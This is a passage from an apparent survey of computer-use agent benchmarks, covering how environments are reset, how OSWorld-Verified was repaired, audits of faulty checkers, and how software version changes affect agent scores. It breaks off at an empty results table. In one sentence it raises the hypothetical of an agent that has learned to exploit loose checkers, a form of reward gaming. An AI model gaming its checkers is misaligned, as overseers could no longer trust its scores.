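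Compared with a clean start, success across five models fell by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on DeepSWE, a collection of tasks in code repositories, and by 20.6 to 34.9 points on Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a command line. The models' ranking on DeepSWE also changed. Agents tended to accept the work they found. In 58.9% to 88.2% of failed DeepSWE runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning, although the same agents passed most of those tests from a clean start.

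These losses are much larger than those in *No Reset*, probably in part because of the choice of starting states. Li and colleagues used only states where work on the same task looked complete but was unfinished. On DeepSWE, half of these states already passed at least 98.4% of the hidden tests, so the remaining faults were easy to miss. Most leftover state on a desktop comes from other tasks and is less misleading. The nearest desktop equivalent would be a second attempt at the same task without a reset.

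A benchmark can test agents on a used computer and still reset it before each attempt. Li and colleagues rebuilt and saved each of their 198 states, and every attempt started from its own copy. A desktop benchmark could likewise start every agent from the same snapshot, with VLC's menus already hidden and the Downloads folder full of someone else's files.

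## OSWorld 2.0 and OS-Omni: resetting user profiles, long tasks and several platforms

Several benchmarks from 2026 start every agent on a computer that someone appears to have used for years. In one task, the agent has to work out what the user usually tips on food deliveries, so the machine needs a record of past orders that matches the bank account and mailbox. Each reset must restore this history in every program that holds part of it.

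*MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) provides such a computer for one fictional user, Michael Scott, the manager in the television comedy *The Office*. His Linux desktop holds 2,398 emails, 1,812 bank transactions, 679 calendar events and a browser history of 10,746 page visits. He also has accounts on 17 websites that imitate real services and run inside the virtual machine.

A written profile describes Scott's finances, friends, travel and routines. A deterministic program turns this profile into databases, documents and browser history. It writes related records together, so a trip to Philadelphia appears as a booking, two bank charges, a calendar entry, two boarding passes, three emails and some chat messages. Jang and colleagues run this program when they build the machine, then start the machine once and save a snapshot. Their harness restores the snapshot before each of the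 184 tasks.

Resetting only some of the websites is risky because they are linked. When an agent orders food, the delivery site posts a charge to the bank and sends a confirmation email. A script that cleared only the delivery site would leave the charge behind, which could affect another task where the agent must work out whether Scott can afford two holidays given his credit-card balance. Restoring the snapshot removes the order, the charge and the email together.

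The snapshot alone does not fix the date. One task asks how much Scott sent through the payment service Zelle in the two most recent complete months. If the virtual machine's clock follows the real date, those months will eventually fall after the last transaction in his account.

### Hosted websites in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides a separate workspace for each of 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to claim the costs of a conference trip. It starts with a reimbursement guide open in LibreOffice Writer and browser tabs open on a mailbox, a bank and an expenses system. The mailbox contains the receipts, the bank account shows the matching charges, and an earlier expense report gives the employee number needed for the new claim. The names, dates and amounts had to agree across all of these. The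 tasks use real or adapted documents where possible, and invented records where privacy or control of the test required them.

The 31 websites are hosted copies. They avoid many of the problems OSWorld had with Google Drive, because a copy does not change its layout, block a laboratory's IP address or ask for a phone number. The copies have their own names, such as MailHub for Gmail and VaultBank for Chase, so an agent that closes a tab does not go to the real Gmail by mistake. Agents can still search the open web, and what they find there can change between runs.

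Each copy stores its data as JSON, a structured text format. Before a run, the setup script writes the task's initial data to the site and starts it. A browser cookie identifies each agent, and the site stores that agent's records and uploaded files under that identity. Several agents can therefore use one site at once without changing each other's data, which was impossible with a shared Google account. After the run, the checker reads the site's final data, and a reset can delete the records and uploads together.

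This arrangement makes the cookie part of the starting state. An agent that cleared its cookies halfway through a task could appear to the site as a new user, while its unfinished claim remained under the old identity. The arrangement also means that restoring the virtual machine may not reset a site that several machines share. If only the machine's reset worked, the agent could find the right documents on the desktop but the previous agent's claim in the expenses system.

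To limit configuration drift, Yuan and colleagues publish a list with each release that specifies the exact versions of the tasks, website code, OSWorld code and Ubuntu images. They make any corrections in a new release and leave the old one unchanged. They advise comparing scores only between runs on the same release, and each run's record includes the release and machine image it used.

### Messages that arrive during a task

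In ten of the tasks, new information arrives while the agent is working. In one, the agent fills in purchase orders under rules that a manager posted in a chat channel. Later messages allow an exception for one item, then raise the hardware budget and change the approved supplier. An agent that reads the channel only at the start will follow outdated rules.

The timing of such messages can affect the score as much as the files on the machine. If a correction arrives after ten minutes, a fast agent may already have finished the order while a slow one has barely begun. Sending it after a fixed number of steps does not solve this, because some agents put several tool calls (single commands such as a click) into one step. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 took 103 steps per task when it could do this, and Claude Opus 4.7 took 318 when it could not. A message after 50 steps would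 reach the first agent about halfway through its work and the second less than a sixth of the way through.

A benchmark could instead send the message when the agent reaches a certain point, such as opening the order spreadsheet. The change would then come at a similar stage for every agent that opened it. But GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly in this task, so a trigger based on the spreadsheet's window opening might never have fired.

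Some tasks also need information that only the user has. In an application for a visa document, the financial certificate shows \$12,000 but the programme costs \$18,000, and the agent is supposed to ask for a new certificate. A language model plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts. Yuan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6. They had people check the answers of four model configurations. Three always answered reasonably, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so about 96% of the time.

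Another laboratory can run the same release with a different simulated user. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports results on the June release using its official tasks and websites, but Qwen 3.7-Plus serves as the agent, the simulated user and the judge of open-ended parts of the work. Yuan and colleagues did not include this model in the four configurations they checked. A different simulated user could give the agent a less helpful answer even if every file and website were identical, so the release number does not fully describe the test.

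### Why a small setup fault costs more in a long task

Claude Opus 4.7 makes about 318 tool calls per task in OSWorld 2.0, compared with about 30 in the original benchmark. One missing record can affect a task of this length. In a 493-step example run of the expense claim, the agent opened the earlier expense report at step 139 and used the employee details from it at step 290.

If the setup script had failed to load that report, nothing would have looked wrong for the first 138 steps, while the agent read the guide and collected receipts. The agent would then have searched for an employee number that was nowhere on the machine. OSWorld 2.0 counts a task as complete only if every check passes, and tasks have about 27 checks on average, so the missing number alone could make an otherwise successful run fail. Someone reviewing the run would also have to trace the failure back through hundreds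 of steps.

A long task usually depends on more programs than a short one, and any of them can start incorrectly. The expense claim uses five. If each were independently ready 99% of the time, all five would be ready 95.1% of the time.

The machine also has more time to go wrong during the run. If each tool call has a probability *q* of meeting a fault that ruins the task, the probability of at least one such fault in *n* calls is

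$$P = 1-(1-q)^n$$

If each call independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fault, the chance of at least one fault is 3.0% over 30 calls and 27.3% over 318. The calculation exaggerates the difference if agents can recover from some faults, for example by taking another screenshot when a page loads slowly.

Each spoiled task also affects the overall result more, because one task is worth 0.9 percentage points in a benchmark of 108 tasks and 0.3 points in one of 369. Repeating a task is expensive too. It costs about \$36 with Claude Opus 4.7 and \$76 with Claude Opus 4.8 in the tests with one tool call per step.

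Yuan and colleagues provide some evidence that such problems occur in practice. GPT-5.5 labelled reports of 108 runs by each of four models, and people verified the labels. In 33 to 46 runs per model, the failure may have involved a mismatch between the task's intended or visible state and what the environment or checker recorded. This category includes faulty resets, expired sessions and missing files, but also scoring errors, so these counts do not give the rate of setup faults. To measure that rate, a laboratory would have to check the starting state before every run, as was done for WindowsAgentArena-V2.

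### Three layers of setup in OS-Omni

Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Omni*, extended this kind of testing beyond Linux. Their first release has 300 tasks: 48 each for Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web, and 12 that combine a desktop with an Android phone. Setup has the same three layers on every system:

1. **Platform baseline.** The harness returns the operating system and its programs to a clean state.
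2. **Task data.** The setup script adds the documents, emails, contacts or database records that the task needs.
3. **Window arrangement.** The script opens the programs and brings the right windows or screens into view.

The order matters because restoring the baseline last would erase the task's data, and a program opened before its data arrived might show an empty list. Failures also differ in severity, because an agent can often recover from a badly arranged window by opening the program itself but cannot recreate a missing email.

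For 180 of the 300 tasks, Shen and colleagues use programs they wrote themselves, including a bank, a shop and a travel site. These programs start from fixed data, and those that depend on the date use a fixed date. The date in the bank is always 1 June 2026, so a transfer scheduled for the following week has the same status in every run. Before the agent takes control, the setup script resets the program's data, adds the task's records, opens the program and verifies the starting state. OSWorld's cursor task did not verify its starting state.

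The programs also keep a log of important actions, which lets the checker detect when an agent sends the same bank transfer twice. The log needs resetting along with the account balance, because an old transfer left in it could make a correct new one look like a duplicate.

### One reset method for each system

On Linux, OS-Omni restores a virtual machine snapshot. As in OSWorld, this does not control the host's speed or anything on an outside server.

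On Windows, the harness restores the virtual machine's saved disk, which recovers files, installed programs and settings but not running programs. Windows therefore has to start again, and background services or slow first launches can make one start differ from another. Each laboratory also has to activate its own copy of Windows for copyright reasons, which can add differences between set-ups.

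For macOS, Shen and colleagues clone a baseline machine with Tart, a tool for running macOS virtual machines on Apple computers. The agent changes only the clone, but any mistake in the baseline is copied to every clone. The hardware can also limit who can repeat the test. OS-Omni's macOS and iOS tasks need an Apple computer, while according to *MacArena*, an older benchmark, macOSWorld, uses virtual machines that are incompatible with Apple's own chips.

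The iOS tasks run in a simulator, a program that runs iPhone apps on a Mac. Cloning it copies the simulated phone's apps, data and settings. But the simulator relies on the Mac's operating system, so two identical clones can behave differently if one runs on a Mac that has newer software or is busier.

Android preparation uses the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a command-line tool for controlling Android devices. The script can clear an app's data, delete files and change settings, but it may miss changes that its author did not expect. For example, clearing a photo editor's data may leave behind pictures that an agent exported to shared storage. Shen and colleagues also describe resetting the emulator, the program that imitates the phone, before ADB adds the task's data. If that reset restores all of the emulator's storage, it also removes the exported pictures.

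For the 12 tasks that use a phone and a desktop, both devices have to start clean. The checker requires the phone to contain exactly the expected new records, so a calendar entry left over from an earlier run could cause an agent to fail even if it did everything correctly.

Agents' scores differ greatly between these systems. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85.4% of the Linux tasks and 41.7% of the iOS tasks. People completed 74.6% on Linux and 75.2% on iOS, so faulty resets probably did not make many more tasks impossible on iOS than on Linux. Faulty resets could still explain part of the gap, because a person can wait for a slow screen or reopen a missing app more easily than an agent can.

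### The case for containers

An agent may change only one program during a test, but restoring a full snapshot resets the whole machine. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MCPWorld*, argue that this takes too much time and too many resources for tests that need frequent resets. Their benchmark has 201 tasks in ten desktop programs, for agents that use the screen, send commands directly to a program, or do both.

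The programs run in a container, which packages software with the files it needs but shares the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. Before each task, a reset restores the saved user data of the program involved and restarts the program. The reset is quicker and smaller because it does not restore the whole system or the program's memory.

The strength of this argument depends on the length of the task. Jang and colleagues' virtual machine takes about 90 seconds to start. OSWorld 2.0's harness pauses for 3 seconds after each action, which adds up to about 90 seconds in a task of 30 actions and 16 minutes in one of 318. A restart adds little to the longer task. But 156 of MCPWorld's tasks take about ten steps or fewer, and for those the restart could take longer than the task. A snapshot that includes memory can avoid the restart, although that memory still has to be stored and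 loaded.

Restoring only saved data also limits where a task can begin. Yan and colleagues give the example of a programmer who has paused a program to find an error. The values the programmer needs to inspect exist only in memory, so restoring files cannot recover them. A script would have to run the program to the same point again, with the same timing problems as OSWorld's cursor task. Unsaved text and clipboard contents present the same difficulty.

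An agent may also change more than the program it was asked to use. In one OSWorld 2.0 run that Yuan and colleagues describe, an agent found only about 398 megabytes of free disk space, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio files anyway and filled the disk. If a laboratory kept the same container and restored only the audio program's data, those files could remain, and the next agent might be unable to save its work. Starting a new container for each task would remove the files.

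A Linux container uses the host's kernel, so it cannot run Windows or macOS, and a benchmark like OS-Omni still needs virtual machines for those systems. Jang and colleagues combine the two methods by running their virtual machine inside a Docker container and restoring the machine from a snapshot, so a laboratory that reports using Docker may still be resetting a whole machine.

The table compares the reset methods, with times and sizes from the benchmarks that give them.

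| Reset method | What it restores | Time or storage | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine snapshot (OSWorld, MyPCBench, OS-Omni on Linux) | Files, programs and settings, and running programs if the snapshot includes memory | About 90 seconds to start the machine in MyPCBench | Host speed, outside servers |
| Restored machine storage (OS-Omni on Windows) | Files, programs and settings | 30 gigabytes for Windows Agent Arena's golden image | Running programs, differences between one start and the next |
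| Clone of a virtual machine or simulator (OS-Omni on macOS and iOS) | The baseline's files, apps and settings | – | Mistakes in the baseline, differences between host Macs |
| Container with restored program data (MCPWorld) | The saved data of the program under test | Quicker and smaller than a full snapshot, without exact figures | Program memory, unsaved work, changes elsewhere if the container stays in use |
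| Scripted preparation (OS-Omni on Android) | The apps, files and settings that the script covers | – | Changes that the script's author did not expect |
| Website data reset (OSWorld 2.0) | One identity's records and uploads on a hosted site | – | The desktop, the open web, data under another cookie |

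## OSWorld-Verified: repairing a benchmark whose surroundings had changed

Unlike *OSWorld 2.0*, the original OSWorld sent agents to real websites instead of hosted ones. In the 15 months after its release in April 2024, some of those sites changed their layouts, blocked automated visitors or dropped features that tasks needed. Laboratories also found faults unrelated to the web. In July 2025, XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind the benchmark, released a repaired version called OSWorld-Verified.

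The group had collected about 300 reports of faults, many from companies that used the benchmark, including OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance. About ten people then spent roughly two months checking the reports and making repairs. If they worked full time, that is around 3,200 hours of work, eight times as much as went into the checks before the first release.

### Faults in the environment

Many of the faults were in the machine or in the services it depended on.

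| Cause | Example | XLANG Lab's repair |
|---|---|---|
| A website changed | speedtest.net removed the option to export results as a CSV file, a plain-text table | Update checkers to suit the current sites |
| A website blocked agents | Budget.com, a car-hire site, began to show CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors | Use a proxy, or switch to a similar site |
| A date expired or a booking became unavailable | Albion Basin, the location in a reservation task, was no longer available | Choose another location and extend booking periods from four months to eight or more |
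| Fonts were missing | Text in Writer and Impress files had the wrong formatting | Install all the fonts |
| Programs started slowly on new cloud machines | LibreOffice took a minute to open for the first time | Halve the machine image to 25 gigabytes and adjust the disk's speed |
| Delays suited one machine type and not another | The t3.medium and t3.large machines on AWS needed different pauses between actions | Adjust the pauses for each type |
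| The file host blocked downloads | Google Drive sometimes stopped supplying task files to everyone | Move all the files to Hugging Face |

Only some of these faults developed over time. A snapshot restored in 2025 still had the LibreOffice version and fonts of 2024, so the missing fonts had probably affected results from the start. The slow first launches began with the move to AWS. The websites and booking dates would have changed even if every laboratory had kept its original machine.

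A change to a website can break a task's checker without making the task harder for the agent. OSWorld checks many web tasks by reading the HTML of the page in the browser's active tab. HTML is the code that describes a page's contents, and many of its elements have a class name that a checker can use to find them. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post by the computer scientist Daniel Kang, describes a site that removed the class name `search-date`. An agent could still choose the right date on the page, but the checker could no longer find it and returned a failure.

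In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section of the original OSWorld. They estimate that this lowered the section score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent, by 28 percentage points. Since 13 out of 46 is also 28%, the estimate holds only if UI-TARS would have passed all 13 tasks with working checkers. Across all 369 OSWorld tasks, the same 13 could lower a score by at most 3.5 percentage points.

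XLANG Lab rewrote some of these checkers to examine the page's web address instead of its HTML. The address of a search page often contains the search terms, and it may stay the same when a designer rearranges the page. But addresses change too, and the address format of Apple's product comparison page had already changed, so XLANG Lab added a function that accepts approximate matches. This function still works after small changes to a site, but if the matching is too loose, it could also accept a page with the wrong search settings.

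These repairs also added to OSWorld's task files a rating of how likely a task's surroundings are to change. Maintainers can use it to decide which tasks to recheck first.

### Ambiguous instructions and faulty checkers

Other reports concerned tasks that were flawed on any machine. One instruction asked for a purple background without saying whether light purple would do. Another was to "fill all blank cells", which could mean every empty cell or only those in a certain range.

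Some checkers rejected correct work. In one task, the agent had to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document. Selecting both paragraphs together also changed the empty line between them, while selecting them one at a time did not. A user would accept either result, but the checker did not accept both.

XLANG Lab had also marked some tasks as impossible because its members had not thought of a solution. One task was to customise the background of VS Code, which the built-in settings could not do but an extension could. An agent passed only if it gave up, so one that installed the extension failed.

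Environment faults make results differ between laboratories and dates. For example, a website may show a CAPTCHA to one network address but not to another. An overly strict checker gives the same wrong result everywhere, so two laboratories can get matching scores that both misrepresent what the agent did.

A task can also have both kinds of fault. In one, the agent had to switch off Bluetooth on a machine where Bluetooth was unavailable. The agent could reasonably report success, because Bluetooth was off, or report that the task was impossible, because there was no switch to use.

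### Changing checkers before instructions

For tasks with real faults, XLANG Lab mainly changed the checkers and rewrote instructions only when it had to. It said it wanted to keep the tasks as they were and "maintain score continuity". In the double-spacing task, for instance, the lab could make the checker accept both versions of the document without giving the agent new instructions.

The rule can save laboratories from rerunning tasks. If only the checker changes, a laboratory that saved the agent's final files can score them again. A new instruction can lead the agent to act differently from the first step onward, so the laboratory has to run the task again. Rescoring is also impossible if the old checker needed a live web page that nobody saved.

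Some tasks test whether the agent recognises that a program lacks a feature. Accepting a workaround would change what these tasks measure, so XLANG Lab added limits to some instructions, such as using only a program's built-in features.

Even if only the checker changes, scores from before and after the change may not be comparable. XLANG Lab replaced pass-or-fail scoring with fractional scores in a function that compares Word documents. It also changed a checker for e-books to average the scores of a book's parts instead of multiplying them. If two parts are right and one is wrong, the same file scores 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 before the repair and 0.67 after it.

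### Epoch AI's audit

Epoch AI later examined the 361 tasks that do not involve Google Drive. One reviewer categorised every task, and a second reviewed a random sample. Most of the percentages in the audit reflect how often the two agreed, which makes them less dependent on one person's judgement. They are still estimates, and the reviewers disagreed about how much ambiguity was acceptable.

Epoch AI arrived at a figure of about 10%, or roughly 36 tasks, for each of three problems:

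- **Live data.** These tasks need information from websites that can change. In one, the agent has to find the cheapest hotel in New York on TripAdvisor. The checker locates parts of the page by absolute XPath, a route through the page's nested elements, so one extra box near the top could make it miss everything below.
- **Serious errors.** These make a task invalid. One task asks for a median price, for which Epoch AI calculated 25.27 while the reference answer was 24.93.
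- **Later edits.** XLANG Lab had changed the instructions of these tasks since the Verified release.

The three groups may overlap, so they do not add up to 30% of the benchmark. An error rate of 10% is normal for AI benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

Some checkers were too strict and others too lenient. In the car-hire task, the user gives only the pick-up and return days, but the checker also requires both times to be noon. In a spreadsheet task, the user complains that the cells are too big and asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit". The sheet starts at 260%, and the checker accepts any lower value, even 10%, which makes the text unreadable.

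According to Epoch AI, the July 2025 release updated most task instructions and most checkers, which fits poorly with XLANG Lab's rule of changing instructions only when necessary. The move from Google Drive to Hugging Face may explain the discrepancy, since it would have changed the download links in many task files even where the wording stayed the same. Comparing only the instructions before and after the release would show whether most of them changed.

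### Correct work that the checkers failed

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures, because an audit of tasks cannot show how often faults in the tasks affect actual runs. Of these, 57 were published runs by three agents on OSWorld-Verified, and the other 93 came from four benchmarks of web and office work.

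Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, separately reviewed every run, including the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. They had to choose between four explanations for each recorded failure:

1. The agent really had failed.
2. The agent had succeeded, but the checker had rejected its work.
3. The task was broken.
4. The evidence was unclear.

For genuine failures, the models also classified the agent's mistake. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers or each other's. These were all 74 runs where the models' answers differed on the explanation or the kind of mistake, and a sample of 30 where they matched. Dong and colleagues used the human groups' answer when the two groups agreed, and a majority vote otherwise. For the remaining 46 runs, they used the answer the two models shared.

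They concluded that 23 of the 150 failure verdicts were wrong (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 cases the checker had rejected correct work, and in seven the task was broken. On OSWorld, 10 of 57 verdicts were wrong (17.5%). Eight of these came from checkers that rejected valid solutions, and the other two came from a single broken task.

Dong and colleagues used the Wilson interval, which suits proportions from small samples. For a proportion *p* in a sample of *n*, the 95% interval is

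$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

With *p* = 10/57 and *n* = 57, this gives 9.8% to 29.4% for OSWorld. The range is too wide to show that OSWorld is worse than the other benchmarks. It also covers only sampling uncertainty, and the reviewers differed considerably. On the 104 runs everyone reviewed, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% for Claude Sonnet to 20.2% for one of the human groups. Those runs included every disagreement between the models, so they were harder to judge than a typical run.

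The broken OSWorld task concerned the computer's battery percentage. Linux provides battery information in a folder called `/sys/class/power_supply`, but that folder was empty on the released virtual machine, so no agent could complete the task. Resetting the machine would not help, because the snapshot restored the same empty folder. The task was still in the benchmark after the 2025 repairs.

Dong and colleagues looked only at recorded failures, so they could not detect false successes, where a checker passes work that is wrong. The zoom task shows that these can happen in OSWorld-Verified. If they were common, scores could be too high even though checkers also reject correct work.

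In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) had people review every run that OSWorld-Verified's checkers had passed in their experiments, and found no false successes. An agent asked to zoom out a little presumably chose a sensible size, so the loose checker caused no false success. An agent that had learned to exploit checkers might behave differently.

Two of their reviewers also examined the failures of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 55.9% on 361 tasks. They agreed that 34 of its roughly 159 failures, or 21%, were really successes. That share is within the range that Dong and colleagues' sample gives for OSWorld. Counting those 34 runs as successes would raise the model's score to about 65%.

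In one of the 34, the agent had to rename a photo after the mountain in it. The agent chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the checker accepted only "Huashan Mountain.jpg", "Mount Hua.jpg" and a few similar names. In another, the agent changed Chrome's language to Korean by running commands instead of using the menus, and the checker rejected the result.

*VeriCUA* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to check other agents' work, contains similar evidence. Its verifier passed 28 OSWorld runs that the official checker had failed, and the official checker was wrong in about 18 of them. These figures cover only cases where the two disagreed, so they do not give an error rate for the whole benchmark.

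Like setup errors, these faults lower the scores of strong agents the most. If 36 of 361 tasks rejected every correct answer, an agent that did everything right would score 90%, and all of its recorded failures would be errors in the benchmark. Developers who studied those failures would be trying to fix problems the agent did not have.

### Repair or continuity

These audits give XLANG Lab good reason to keep repairing the benchmark, but Epoch AI objects that repairs also change the test. If a task that was impossible last year works this year, scores rise even if the agents are no better. Epoch AI calls continual updating "highly atypical" for a benchmark that isn't presented as live, and considers the value of comparisons over time uncertain.

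Someone can separate the two effects by running an old agent on both versions. Let *S*(A, 1) be the score of an old agent A on the original benchmark, and *S*(B, 2) the score of a newer agent B on the repaired one. Then

$$S(B,2)-S(A,1)=\big[S(B,2)-S(A,2)\big]+\big[S(A,2)-S(A,1)\big]$$

The first bracket is the difference between the agents on the same tasks, and the second is the effect of the repairs. Suppose A scored 40% on the original version and 46% on the repaired one, where B scored 60%. Of the apparent 20-point gain, 14 points come from the better agent and 6 from the repairs.

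XLANG Lab reran a number of models on the repaired tasks, and it asks laboratories to compare new results only with other new results. Those comparisons give the first bracket. Measuring the second requires running both versions of the benchmark at about the same time, while the old agent is still available, because a later run of the original would also reflect further changes to websites.

The human baseline shows how easily scores from the two versions get mixed. XLANG Lab's announcement compared the best agent's 60.76% on the repaired benchmark with a human score of about 72% from the original study, and concluded that the agent had reached 84.4% of human capability. But the people in that study worked on the unrepaired tasks, and some of the faults probably lowered their score. If people could complete 80% of the repaired tasks, for example, the agent would be at 76% of the human level.

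Scores would also have become harder to compare if the benchmark had been left alone. If a website removes a button that a task depends on, scores can fall even though neither the task file nor the agents have changed. XLANG Lab also found that laboratories had begun to repair or modify tasks privately, some of them to get higher scores. Without a common repair, each laboratory would have been running a different version of OSWorld, which is one reason XLANG Lab now offers to run tests centrally.

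### Would frozen releases solve the problem?

OSWorld-Verified was an in-place upgrade, with the new tasks in the same location as the old ones. Two laboratories that downloaded it a few months apart could therefore have different instructions without knowing it. OSWorld 2.0 instead has numbered releases that never change, so anyone comparing with an older result can go back to the release that produced it.

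The checklist by Zhu and colleagues in effect requires such a system. One item requires developers to freeze the environment at release, and another requires them to plan for continued task updates. Zhu and colleagues assessed OSWorld before the repairs and found that it failed both. Numbered releases can satisfy both requirements, which would conflict if a benchmark could have only one current version.

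For tasks that run entirely inside the virtual machine, frozen releases would address Epoch AI's objection and still let XLANG Lab make repairs. Each release would have to freeze the machine image, starting files, instructions, setup scripts and checkers together, and laboratories would have to state the release number. According to Epoch AI, even recent references often call OSWorld-Verified simply "OSWorld", so the harness should record the release number in every results file automatically.

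A frozen release also keeps its mistakes. The battery task would remain impossible until the next release, and laboratories might be slow to switch because their earlier scores would no longer be comparable. The maintainers could publish a list of known faults for each release. Laboratories could then report two scores from the same run, one for all the tasks and one that excludes the faulty ones.

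Freezing the benchmark does little for the tenth of tasks that need live data, because sites such as TripAdvisor would keep changing while the checkers still matched the old pages. Live websites remain a problem in newer benchmarks. *WebFovea* (2026) tested an agent on 100 tasks from WebRetriever, a benchmark of questions about live websites. In 13 tasks, the reference answer no longer matched the site or used a different definition, and 16 sites were unreachable from the researchers' network.

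A benchmark can include hosted copies of websites in its release, as OSWorld 2.0 does, but someone has to build and maintain them, and they cannot test how an agent copes when a real site changes. A benchmark that keeps its live tasks could score them separately. OSWorld could report one score for the roughly 325 tasks that do not need live data and another, with the test date, for the other 36 or so. Laboratories could compare the first score across years within a release. *WebFovea* suggests storing a dated screenshot with each reference answer, so that a later laboratory can see whether the agent was wrong or the page had changed.

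## Deskif-Bench and a GitLab experiment: the same tasks on different software versions

The websites in OSWorld changed while agents, tasks and checkers were changing too, so nobody can say how much the website changes alone affected the scores. Measuring the effect of an update requires changing the software version while keeping everything else fixed. Two research groups did this in 2026, one with desktop programs and the other with GitLab, a web application where software teams store code and track problems.

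### Six desktop programs, four releases each

Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, built Deskif-Bench, a set of 255 tasks in six desktop programs. They chose widely used programs from five domains, with long release histories and very different kinds of output file. For each program, they took the newest available release and three earlier ones, spaced at roughly equal time intervals.

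| Program | Domain | Tasks | Releases, oldest to newest | DeepSeek V4 Flash, newest release | Claude Haiku 4.5, newest release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice Writer | Office work | 56 | 6.4.7, 7.2.7, 7.6.7, 24.8.7 | 76.8% | 73.2% |
| LibreOffice Impress | Office work | 48 | As for Writer | 58.3% | 52.1% |
| Inkscape | 2D graphics | 31 | 1.0.2, 1.2.2, 1.3.2, 1.4.3 | 80.6% | 77.4% |
| Blender | 3D modelling | 35 | 2.79, 2.83.13, 3.6.23, 4.2.9 | 54.3% | 57.1% |
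| QGIS | Maps | 54 | 3.10.14, 3.22.16, 3.34.6, 3.44.9 | 68.5% | 64.8% |
| FreeCAD | Engineering design | 31 | 0.20.2, 0.21.2, 1.0.2, 1.1.1 | 96.8% | 74.2% |

These agents wrote code that called each program's functions through its programming interface. They did not use the screen or the mouse, so a moved button could not affect them. The experiment measures how releases differ for an agent that writes code, which is only part of what a GUI agent has to handle after an update.

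The checkers inspect the saved file, such as a drawing or a slide deck, which can be correct whichever release produced it. The same checkers and tolerances therefore work for every release. A checker that looked for a particular button or dialog would need rewriting for each release, and the rewriting could itself change the score. Wu and colleagues took 102 tasks from OSWorld and OpenComputer, another desktop benchmark, and left out tasks that only change the display, such as setting the zoom to 150%. They also dropped any task that was impossible in one of the releases, so Deskif-Bench does not test what happens when an update removes a feature.

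Each model attempted each task three times on each release, which makes 6,120 attempts. A task counts as solved if at least one of the three attempts passes, a measure known as pass@3. This is far more lenient than Pass^k, which requires every attempt to succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@3} = 1-(1-p)^3$$

An agent that succeeds half the time scores 87.5% on pass@3, and one that succeeds 70% of the time scores 97.3%. A 20-point gain in reliability raises the score by only about 10 points, so pass@3 can hide much of an update's effect on an agent that already solves most tasks.

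### Were the newer releases harder?

DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 both did better on the newest release than on the oldest in all six programs. The largest gains were in QGIS, where DeepSeek rose from 41% to 69% and Haiku from 33% to 65%. In Impress, DeepSeek rose from 40% to 58% and Haiku from 33% to 52%, or nine more tasks for each model.

If the release made no difference, the chance of twelve rises out of twelve would be about 1 in 4,096. That overstates the evidence, because both models attempted the same tasks on the same releases, so their results are not independent. Counting each of the six programs once gives 1 in 64, which is still fairly good evidence of a real effect. However, this compares only the first and last releases in a long series, and a single update in between could have made things worse.

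Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to two changes in the programs. Newer releases make their functions easier to find and describe them more fully, and in QGIS the average description grew by 20%. Newer releases also offer functions closer to what a user wants done. For example, one task asks for a map of countries coloured by GDP in bands of equal width. In QGIS 3.10, the agent had to build eleven bands one by one, and it failed after 33 turns. QGIS 3.44 has a function that makes all the bands from a single width, and the same agent finished in 11 turns.

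The explanation is plausible but less well supported than the result it explains. Wu and colleagues counted turns and function calls only for tasks that a model solved on all four releases, because failed attempts can stop at any point. This excludes the tasks that raised the score by going from failure to success. The measurements also differ between the two models. On the newest QGIS release, Haiku used 30% fewer function calls but spent the same amount of time exploring the program, while DeepSeek used 4% more calls but spent less time exploring.

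The Impress figures matter to laboratories running OSWorld because its guide specifies LibreOffice 7.3.7.2, which falls between the second and third releases in the table. An agent that writes code to edit slides might do better with the latest LibreOffice, and its developers could mistake the difference for progress in the model.

### GitLab 15.7, 16.11 and 18.9

In *SKILL.nb*, El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026) tested browser agents on the 180 GitLab tasks in WebArena-Verified, a benchmark that hosts its own copies of websites. They upgraded the benchmark's copy of GitLab from 15.7 to 16.11 and 18.9 with GitLab's official procedure, which kept the projects and other task data. GitLab introduced new navigation in 16.0 and rearranged the project overview page in 16.11, and most of the tasks involve projects. Every agent used the model GPT-5.3 Codex with a limit of 30 steps, and the researchers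 reset the browser and site before each task.

The experiment was mainly about stored procedures, the notes or code that an agent saves from earlier tasks to reuse in later ones. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) saves workflows and ReasoningBank saves strategies, and both add them to the model's prompt as advice. SKILL.nb, the researchers' own system, saves written instructions for each step, adds code only for steps that enough past runs support, and tests the page before and after each step. If a test fails, the agent falls back on the instructions or on a plain statement of the step's purpose.

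El Hattami and colleagues ran each system from scratch on all three versions. They then ran it on the two newer versions with the procedures it had saved on 15.7, restoring those procedures before every task. The table gives the number of tasks completed out of 180.

| System | 16.11, from scratch | 16.11, procedures from 15.7 | 18.9, from scratch | 18.9, procedures from 15.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
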